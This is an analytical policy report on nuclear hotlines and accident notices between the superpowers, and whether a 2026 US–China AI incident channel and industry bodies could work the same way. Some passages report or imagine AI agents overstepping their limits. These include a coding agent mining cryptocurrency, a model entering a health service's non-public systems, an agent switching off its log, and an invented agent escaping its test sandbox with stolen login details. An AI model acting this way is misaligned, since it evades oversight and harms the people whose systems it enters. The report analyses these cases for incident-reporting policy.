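The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried typed messages between their leaders. Neither leader was required to use it, but War on the Rocks reports that they used it dozens of times. According to the US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), Pentagon staff could send a short message to Moscow within five minutes of the president approving it.

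The hotline gave the two governments a way to report an accident, and the 1971 agreement added a duty to do so. The State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that it grew out of arms-control talks, in which both delegations worried about accidental war. Its main duties are in four articles:

| Article | Event | What a country must do | What it may decide for itself |
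|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon | Notify the other immediately, and try to make its own weapon harmless | Whether the incident could lead to nuclear war |
| 3 | Warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference | Notify the other immediately | Whether the event could lead to nuclear war |
| 4 | A planned missile launch beyond its own territory, towards the other country | Notify the other in advance | How far in advance |
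| 5 | Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Act so as to reduce the chance of a misunderstanding | Whether to inform the other or ask for information |

Article 1 commits each country to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to improve them as it thinks necessary. Under Article 6, urgent messages go mainly by hotline, and other messages can go by any suitable route, including through diplomats. The last three articles provide for consultations, set no end date and bring the agreement into force on signature.

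The agreement requires governments to report "immediately" but sets no deadline in minutes or hours, and it has no inspections or penalties. Articles 2 and 3 apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. A government that had put out a fire near a warhead could honestly conclude that no such risk existed and not report the fire.

A secret protocol of 1976 made reporting faster, because nobody would have to draft or translate the first warning during an emergency. It set out six short messages, each consisting of the code word ATOM and a number, and both governments held the full text each one stood for. ATOM 111 reported an incident that might have involved a nuclear detonation. ATOM 222 reported unidentified objects on a warning system and asked for urgent clarification. ATOM 444 reported that a missile without a nuclear warhead had gone off course. The protocol took effect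 in March 1977 and apparently stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### Routine messages from 1988

The agreement of September 1987 created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened in April 1988. The centres took over the advance notices of missile launches under Article 4 and the notices required by other treaties. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. Staff work around the clock and test the line every two hours.

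Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had proposed centres that would also discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. The final agreement was narrower, partly because Soviet negotiators wanted to deal only with nuclear matters. The narrower role probably helped the centres survive, since their staff mostly send standard notices that their governments have agreed in advance. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and Russia kept exchanging notices under the New START arms treaty at close to the usual rate. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but test messages and notices of missile launches continued.

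The centres can also carry unscheduled messages. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its military alert level while the Pentagon's link to Moscow was down. The deputy secretary of state used the Washington centre to tell Russia about the alert and explain that it was "not directed at Russia". Moscow could read the message at once because its centre was already staffed.

In January 1995, by contrast, Norway gave the Russian foreign ministry timely notice that it would launch a research rocket, but the Russian government failed to pass the notice on to the crews of its warning system, and the rocket set off an alarm. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe President Yeltsin and his commanders considering for several minutes whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, doubts this because no disinterested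 source with knowledge of the event has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day.

### Accidents and false alarms that went unreported

It is hard to prove that nobody ever used the accident provisions. By 1977 American presidents had released details of only one set of hotline exchanges, from the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Podvig found almost no Soviet documents on nuclear accidents. The American centre's message counts for 2017 to 2022 have no category for the 1971 agreement, but an urgent accident warning would probably have been sent by hotline anyway.

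Still, governments seem to have given no warning of several events that might have called for one. On 9 November 1979 an American computer system falsely signalled a Soviet missile attack. A few days later the Soviet leader complained to President Carter in the *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* (1979). The message begins "Reports have been received", which suggests that Washington had not told him about the alarm. Brezhnev wrote that such a false signal carried "a tremendous danger".

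In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, White House aide William Odom dismissed Brezhnev's complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Another American official saw little sense in looking for hidden motives, since Washington would have worried about a similar Soviet alarm. If a government's first reaction to a question about an accident is to suspect propaganda, it has little reason to volunteer information about the next one.

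Another obstacle was the lack of time. A month earlier, Odom had received a call at four in the morning about a missile apparently launched from a submarine off Oregon. He wondered how to use the four or five minutes before it struck. A hotline message could have taken that long to reach Moscow, although the code words were meant to shorten this. A government in that position would also be reluctant to tell the suspected attacker what its radar could see. Once the alarm proved false, the risk of war had passed, and arguably the duty to report the alarm had too.

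The Soviet Union had similar alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar station ran a training exercise for a visiting party official without telling his superiors, and the station sent every higher command centre a report of a missile attack from China. In September 1983 a satellite system falsely reported missile launches from the United States. Podvig thinks the danger of the 1983 alarm is somewhat exaggerated, because Soviet commanders would have waited for further evidence before firing. There was also an accident in September 1977, when a nuclear-armed missile exploded while a crew was loading it onto a submarine in Kamchatka. The warhead landed undamaged in the water. Moscow is not known to have told Washington about any of these events.

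### Chernobyl and the submarine K-219

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The minutes of the Politburo (1986), the Soviet Union's ruling committee, show that its members discussed a public statement only on 28 April, after the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius. The head of the KGB noted that few people knew about the accident. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. The government made a brief announcement that evening, after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation.

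Even the Soviet leaders had at first received a misleading account. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov said that the information on the first day had been "more or less calm", and that senior officials found the situation was worse when they flew to the site.

In September 1986 governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to inform others if an accident could spread dangerous amounts of radiation to them. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), attributes the convention partly to the Soviet failure to report Chernobyl promptly. The convention made earlier voluntary guidelines binding, but it lets governments choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

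A week later, on 3 October, leaking missile fuel caused an explosion aboard K-219, a Soviet submarine north of Bermuda that was carrying about 30 nuclear warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan about the accident two hours before the Soviet news agency TASS reported it, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. He assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or radioactive contamination. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1986) for 4 October records the message and adds, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect."

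The submarine sank on 6 October. The Politburo (1986) met that day and decided to inform the Americans, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Soviet public. Gorbachev told his colleagues that Reagan had thanked them for the earlier message. The head of the navy said that corrosion would eventually release some radioactivity at great depth, but that it would not reach the surface. Gorbachev first suggested including this in the statement, then concluded that the statement should rule out contamination. He also wanted it to mention further Soviet measures at the site, to discourage the Americans from salvaging the wreck.

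The Soviet report on K-219 is the closest known example of the accident reports that the 1971 agreement provided for, but the minutes of the meeting do not mention the agreement. Article 2 may not have applied, since Soviet experts had ruled out a nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive (2016) attributes Moscow's openness to the damage done by secrecy over Chernobyl and to the Reykjavik summit with Reagan, which was only days away. American aircraft were also watching the submarine, so Moscow could have hidden little by staying silent.

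### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a secure telephone line between their leaders in 1998 and added one between their defence departments in 2008. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. China left the defence line unused in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Even in ordinary times, a call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice.

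Cooper and Stokes argue that China's leaders value such arrangements mainly for preventing a conventional war with the United States, and that in other situations they find some uncertainty useful for pressuring others. Some of the silence may have a simpler explanation, which is that whoever answers a leader's call must be authorised to speak. After the embassy bombing, a Chinese official could hardly have said anything before the leadership had agreed on a position, whereas a duty officer can receive a written notice without committing the government to anything. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that the Chinese government is unused to routine communication without constant supervision from above. But China has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, so it accepts routine reporting in some circumstances.

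The most durable US–China arrangement is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren see it as a useful model because the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both countries benefit. But China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. Regular meetings can help officers learn from a collision, but they cannot deliver a warning that has to arrive within minutes.

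### Would the same methods work for AI incidents?

Governments were more willing to report what the other side could see anyway. Radar detects a missile launch, and American aircraft were watching K-219. Many AI incidents leave nothing for a foreign government to see. Alibaba's own firewall gave the first sign that its coding agent, ROME, was mining cryptocurrency. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, and that OpenAI itself disclosed the incident.

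A developer has more reason to disclose an incident if it has a victim outside the company, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, or if the model's weights are open and outsiders may publish the fault first. But open weights do not reveal an accident that happens during training.

A shared definition of a reportable incident is also harder to write for AI. Both governments knew what a nuclear detonation was, even though they relied on each other to judge the risk of war. Elmgren and Koh propose defining an AI incident as an event in which a system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. ROME's mining would not meet that test, and neither would the hypothetical coding agent that switches off its log, although Company B would badly want to know about the agent before releasing its own model's weights.

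Even an event that met the definition could be disputed. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power network by itself, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an attack. ROME's own developers first suspected an outside attacker. A quick message saying that nobody had ordered the intrusion could help, as the American message did on 11 September 2001. But China would have less reason to believe this message, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same.

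A few officials in each capital could staff the planned incident channel at all hours. Getting reports to those officials, and warnings from them to developers, would be harder. An official in Washington cannot report an incident that OpenAI has not noticed or has not disclosed, and Elmgren and Koh describe domestic incident reporting in both countries as underdeveloped. After a warning reaches Beijing, someone also has to pass it to the right engineer in Hangzhou. Norway's notice failed at this kind of handover, within a single government.

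Routine messages may be the hardest feature to copy, because arms treaties gave the nuclear centres something to send every day and no comparable AI treaty exists. The nearest equivalent of a planned missile launch is a planned release of open weights. Moonshot, for example, announced the release date of Kimi K3's weights in advance, so a formal notice would have revealed no secrets. Such notices would have little value in themselves, but they would give staff in both capitals regular practice in receiving a message and passing it to people who understand the model.

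## What would the US–China channel for AI incidents carry?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had not publicly explained who would staff the incident channel they agreed on in September, what they would report over it and how soon, or what would happen after a report. The channel looks most useful for an emergency that one government might mistake for an attack by the other. Most safety findings are test results, which officials would probably never send over it.

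### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans saw them as a matter of national security and technology governance. Brookings described the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

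Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It adds that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

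Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry briefing reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). Elmgren and Koh report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected discussions within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. The talks took four months to arrange. Neither government is known to have signed a safety pact or agreed to test models jointly that spring.

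On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) notes that Chinese state media gave no specifics. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussion as part of that weekend's trade consultations.

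Trump and Xi approved the idea later that week in Washington. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI, set up a channel for incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

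Bessent gave the fullest American description in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed the direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

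Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump then told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The phrase therefore refers to no published list of measures. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the phrase does not appear.

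It is unclear whether the next exchange, due in November, took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. A week later, Abiri wrote in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the exchange was due that month. Neither government is known to have announced since then that it happened. An official could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But the leaders left "minimum" undefined in that conversation, so they are unlikely to have settled how the line would work.

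### The American and Chinese accounts

The two governments announced the September agreement separately. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are close but not identical:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
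| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The line | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Further detail | Bessent: alerts, testing before release, human judgement | None of these work areas listed |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence." The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept the ordinary term. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the American wording, its spokesperson still used the term "artificial intelligence," according to Xinhua's account of the reply.

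The difference probably has no practical effect today, because both governments seem to mean the same technology, but it could matter in a written procedure. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. An official who read the word that way could decide not to report an ordinary coding agent that had broken into a company's network. A single line of definitions in the procedure would prevent this.

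The Chinese foreign ministry may not be in charge of the talks. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to "the competent department", Beijing Daily reported. China's lead trade negotiator, He Lifeng, had handled the September talks, which the commerce ministry described as the first dialogue on AI, although officials had met in Geneva two years earlier. On the American side, too, the Treasury has been more prominent than the diplomats. Trade negotiators can get an agreement to their leaders quickly, but they are unlikely to be able to tell whether an agent's behaviour is dangerous.

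### What the two sides still have to settle

EconoTimes found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. Bessent spoke of swift notification, but nobody has published a deadline.

Chinese negotiators seem to see the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, spoke to people involved in the talks and described the plans for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides first had to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which events to report, how quickly, and what information to share.

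Yuyuan Tantian also argued that the arrangement could not remain a verbal promise, and wanted consequences for a government that failed to report. The United States may resist this. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A reporting duty between two governments is far from global governance, but Yuyuan Tantian's call for more countries to have a say in the rules is closer to what Kratsios rejects.

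### Designs for a channel

The two most detailed proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that would write shared definitions, exchange routine information about risks and rules, set procedures for incident alerts, and jointly review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. This would give developers a role close to the channel, which neither government has publicly offered them.

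Elmgren and Koh focus on the alerts. They want the State Department to run the American end because it already hosts the centre that exchanges nuclear notices with Russia. CAISI would supply the technical knowledge. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, so that an alert could reach technical staff without first going up the political hierarchy. The line would carry facts about malfunctions, thefts and losses of control. Other channels would handle intelligence exchanges, clearly hostile acts by either state and arguments about blame.

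| | Elmgren and Koh's alert channel | Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | Yuyuan Tantian's agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it | Diplomats, backed by CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration | Officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists | Not addressed |
| What to report | Events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response | Incidents under a definition still to be written | Losses of control and escapes, with the scope still to be set |
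| How soon | Faster than existing hotlines allow | Under procedures still to be written | Within a deadline still to be set |
| What follows | No enforceable duties | Joint consultation and review | Some penalty for failing to report |

Brookings has put more emphasis on who takes part and what they could safely discuss. After the mismatch in Geneva, it listed the choice of participants among the first things to settle. Kyle Chan, a fellow there, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Such exchanges would suit ordinary safety findings better than an emergency line would. Two engineers could compare ways of testing whether an agent tampers with its logs, for example, without anyone having to declare an incident.

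A much simpler design would set only a deadline. Each government would send the other a confidential first report within, say, 48 hours of learning about an incident, and add details as it found them. This would stop officials from holding a report back until they understood everything. But 48 hours would be far too long if an escaped agent were still running. The deadline would also mean little without an agreed definition of an incident, because a government could always decide that nothing reportable had happened.

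### An invented incident

Suppose Company A, the Californian developer from the earlier examples, discovers on a Monday that an agent left its test environment over the weekend. The agent found a security flaw in the free software that enclosed the test, took a supplier's login details and ran for 19 hours on a rented server. Nobody was hurt, and the company has shut the agent down. Company B, in Hangzhou, uses the same free software and will start testing a similar agent on Friday.

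1. *Company A tells Washington (required only in some cases).* Whether it must report depends on domestic law and on the harm done, which is small here. CAISI already has agreements to test leading developers' models before release, so Company A at least knows whom to call. Its lawyers want to establish the facts first, and it calls on Tuesday.
2. *Washington sends a warning (no published rule requires this).* Several departments have to agree that the event is serious enough. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition it would not be, since it calls for no large-scale response. One official objects that the warning would tell China about an unrepaired hole in software that American companies use. They settle on a short message on Wednesday night.
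3. *Someone in Beijing reads and understands it (no published rule requires this).* Neither government has announced a duty to staff the line around the clock or to acknowledge a message. A duty officer without technical training might not see why an American agent on a rented server concerns China at all.
4. *Beijing tells Company B (no published rule requires this).* The Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments of models before release, so it knows the developers and could alert all of them within an hour. It might also keep the message while its own experts study the hole.
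5. *Company B acts (no published rule requires this).* If the message names the software and describes the hole, an engineer can close it in an afternoon or postpone Friday's test. If officials have cut it down to "an American model left its test environment", she has almost nothing to work with.

With luck, the warning arrives on Thursday. If the definition of an incident covered the event, a 48-hour deadline would help at the second link, because Washington would have to write to Beijing by Thursday even if its officials still disagreed.

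Now suppose that Company B had the accident. Losses this small would not trigger China's requirement to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so the Chinese government might never learn of it. If it did and told Washington, the last step of warning American developers would be easier, because CAISI could use its existing contacts with them, provided nobody had classified the message.

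A company in either country could bypass the governments and report the fault directly to the free software's maintainers. The maintainers could publish a fix, which the other company would receive along with every other user. For a fault like this one, that route would probably be faster than the official channel and lose less detail. A Chinese developer would have to check its disclosure rules first.

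The channel would be much more useful if the agent's server had belonged to a Chinese hospital. Even if China doubted that the intrusion was an accident, a quick description of the agent and how to stop it would help the hospital, and Chinese technicians could check whether the description was right.

### Doubts about the line, and the replies

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought the two sides might use the first talks to agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier model is, but were unlikely to solve any major problem. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported his view in July. The two sides went further than he expected by agreeing to create a channel, but they have not published the basic terms.

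Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this is a serious gap. According to EconoTimes, he warned that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could misread a technical failure as an attack even with a phone line in place. Elmgren and Koh would still start the line now, despite weak incident reporting inside both countries, because it costs little and waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long.

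However, a line that officials start early and then rarely use might decay. Elmgren and Koh therefore want regular messages outside emergencies, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before they face an AI crisis.

Some doubts about the channel concern motives. In May Bessent said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading in AI, and he spoke of spreading American practices and values to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants China to adopt American rules. Elmgren and Koh say that China has demanded concessions for joining earlier arrangements, but they think neither government would make the line conditional on concessions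 if both thought they needed it about equally.

There is some evidence that both countries take AI incidents seriously. Claude Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and worried Chinese specialists, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This doesn't prove that Beijing would keep the channel open during a dispute over Taiwan, since it has left older lines unused during such disputes.

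In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman defended the talks as resting on mutual interest, saying that "the U.S. and China at the governmental level do not trust one another". Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Another Chinese assessment, in *China US launch AI dialogue*, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work, including exchanges on safety evaluation and exercises in which officials rehearse an incident.

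The events of the autumn mostly support them. The United States accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation on 8 September and proposed the notification mechanism 12 days later. It tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, but the leaders still met on the 19th. The same week, the two armed forces held their annual talks on safety at sea and in the air, the arrangement on which Godek and Elmgren modelled their dialogue. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) reports that the officers also agreed on the agenda for their 2027 working group. The AI dialogue has no comparable public schedule, so either government could more easily let it lapse quietly.

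Abiri points out that even with better staffing and clearer definitions, an incident report would come only after something had gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The exchange on testing that Bessent described could be a start. It could also carry findings that the incident line would miss, such as a test that shows whether an agent can escape. Company B could then run that test before its own agent got out. China has not publicly confirmed that this exchange is on the agenda.

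## Could industry safety bodies in the two countries exchange findings?

American developers already exchange some confidential findings through the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum has no Chinese members and no known agreement with any Chinese body. The Chinese industry alliance with the widest reach has its secretariat in a think tank under the industry ministry, so an American company would have to assume that officials could read whatever it sent. The Forum and the alliance could still exchange findings that don't need to stay secret.

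### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still its only members in June 2026, when its executive director addressed a congressional subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). SpaceXAI was not a member, so the Forum does not include even all the leading American developers. It is a non-profit that does not lobby. Its members fund it, and their representatives sit on its board.

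In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who may be responsible.
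- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build weapons, attacking computers or acting autonomously.

The agreement also restricts what the recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a member that learns of a jailbreak may generate data to train its own model to resist it. These limits partly address the worry that a safety finding will help a competitor build a better product, although nobody can easily check how an engineer uses an idea.

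Misbehaviour fits the three categories less well than jailbreaks do. The hypothetical coding agent that switches off its log has a flaw that compromises its intended functionality, so Company A could probably report the flaw as a vulnerability. But the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve someone trying to get around a model's safeguards, so a cautious manager might conclude that the agreement does not cover an agent that misbehaves by itself.

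### What have the members shared?

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests in biology and computer security that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum said that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gave no examples or figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much changed.

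The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 raises doubts about the agreement. OpenAI's agents had behaved strangely inside the company as early as May, and the agreement had been in place for more than a year. OpenAI may have warned the other members privately, but no warning is publicly known.

The Forum's best-documented use in 2026 was to defend its members against the companies that a link with China would have to include. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models by distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Meserole told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that attackers can then exploit the copy if its developer releases it openly. This is a genuine safety argument for preventing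 distillation, though doing so also protects the members' sales.

### Could a Chinese developer join?

The Frontier Model Forum's published membership criteria do not restrict members by nationality. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for these criteria, as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot should meet this definition, since the best open-weight models are much less than a year behind the best closed ones.

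The safety criteria are harder to meet. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and that it supports outside evaluation. It must also commit to at least three years of funding and participation.

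DeepSeek has acknowledged some risks, but it released a version of V4 Pro that was vulnerable to a known jailbreak. It would therefore have trouble showing that its reviews can stop a launch. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closer on safety because its risk framework provides for suspending dangerous models, but its models may not be capable enough to qualify.

A company that met every criterion would still need the goodwill of members that suspect it of copying their models. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported such an accusation against Moonshot in September. If Moonshot applied, it would be asking to join a system in which its prospective partners may be discussing its conduct. No Chinese developer is known to have applied.

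It might be easier for a Chinese developer to exchange findings with the Frontier Model Forum without joining it. In February the Forum announced plans for a trial exchange with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. It did not name any, and SpaceXAI would be a much less controversial first choice than a Chinese developer.

### Possible Chinese counterparts

The AI Industry Alliance of China, founded in 2017, has the best access to developers. Its secretariat is at CAICT, the think tank that tested Chinese coding models. In December 2024, 17 companies signed the alliance's safety commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The commitments include testing their models for serious dangers and being open about what the models can and cannot do.

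The alliance has since collected disclosures about how the signatories carry out these promises. These are useful but mainly show what companies choose to describe. Many leading Chinese developers still publish no safety results with their releases, so the commitments have not made this routine. The alliance is also not known to have an agreement like the Forum's, with rules on what members should share and how others may use it.

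CnAISDA is easier for foreigners to approach. It began work publicly in February 2025 and brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues found in a study for Carnegie that its main role was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government, rather than to test models as the British and American institutes do. It could find an expert to read a foreign warning, but the expert would have to contact DeepSeek or Alibaba separately. Among its best-known members, only Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy are major model developers.

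Concordia AI produces more that a foreign engineer could use directly. In late 2025 it began publishing regular risk assessments of about 50 leading models from China, the United States and Europe. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and loss of control, and rate a model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work. A developer in either country can see how its model compares with others, but Concordia publishes these results rather than sending warnings to a particular company. It is independent of the government and has contacts in both countries, so it could probably find the right engineer, though it has no authority to make anyone respond.

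The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is the least suitable channel for urgent findings. China proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai, and launched it a year later. It is a body for governments, so a technical warning would have to pass through officials before reaching a company. It is also too new to have much of a record.

The table judges each body by its structure. Only the Forum is known to have working rules for sharing confidential findings among developers.

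| Body | Who takes part | State ties | Could it keep a finding from the other country confidential? | Could it pass the finding to developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American developers | Private, but wants to explore sharing with governments | Yes, if its members extend their rules | Yes, in the United States |
| AI Industry Alliance | Chinese companies, including most leading developers | Secretariat under the industry ministry | Not reliably from the ministry | Yes |
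| CnAISDA | Universities, laboratories and think tanks | Government-backed, with state institutions among its members | Doubtful | A few directly, others through contacts |
| Concordia AI | Its own staff | Independent, but subject to Chinese law | Possibly, for findings it need not report | Informally |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Governments | Intergovernmental | No known procedure | Only indirectly |

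### What a link would offer

An industry body can handle details that diplomats would leave out. The Frontier Model Forum says that its narrow agreement brings together the teams building technical solutions to the risks it covers. An engineer who knows how coding agents are trained would understand at once why a missing log matters, and could ask which kinds of job triggered the fault. An official on the government incident channel might have to consult several people before asking the same question.

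Industry bodies can also deal with findings too small for governments. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes formal reports made to an authority after a defined event from the continuing exchange of knowledge. It considers voluntary exchange better suited to near misses and early warning signs. Most of the findings that have already passed between the two countries through publication are of this kind, including the Fudan replication tests and the strange network traffic during the training of Alibaba's ROME agent.

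A link between the industry bodies would need less diplomacy than an agreement between governments, but it might still take a long time to set up. The Forum took 20 months from its founding to sign its first sharing agreement, and all its members were American companies with experienced lawyers. Negotiators of a cross-border agreement would also face a second legal system and much greater suspicion. Once the link existed, a warning could go from one named contact to another within a day.

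### Who else would read the message?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. This problem would be especially serious in China, where companies must report security flaws in their own products to the industry ministry. If the Forum told Alibaba about a flaw in Qwen, the ministry would soon have the details.

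Microsoft, a Forum member, has cut back its early warnings to Chinese security firms. It would be odd for the company to send a collection of jailbreaks to Chinese AI developers while withholding demonstration code from those firms.

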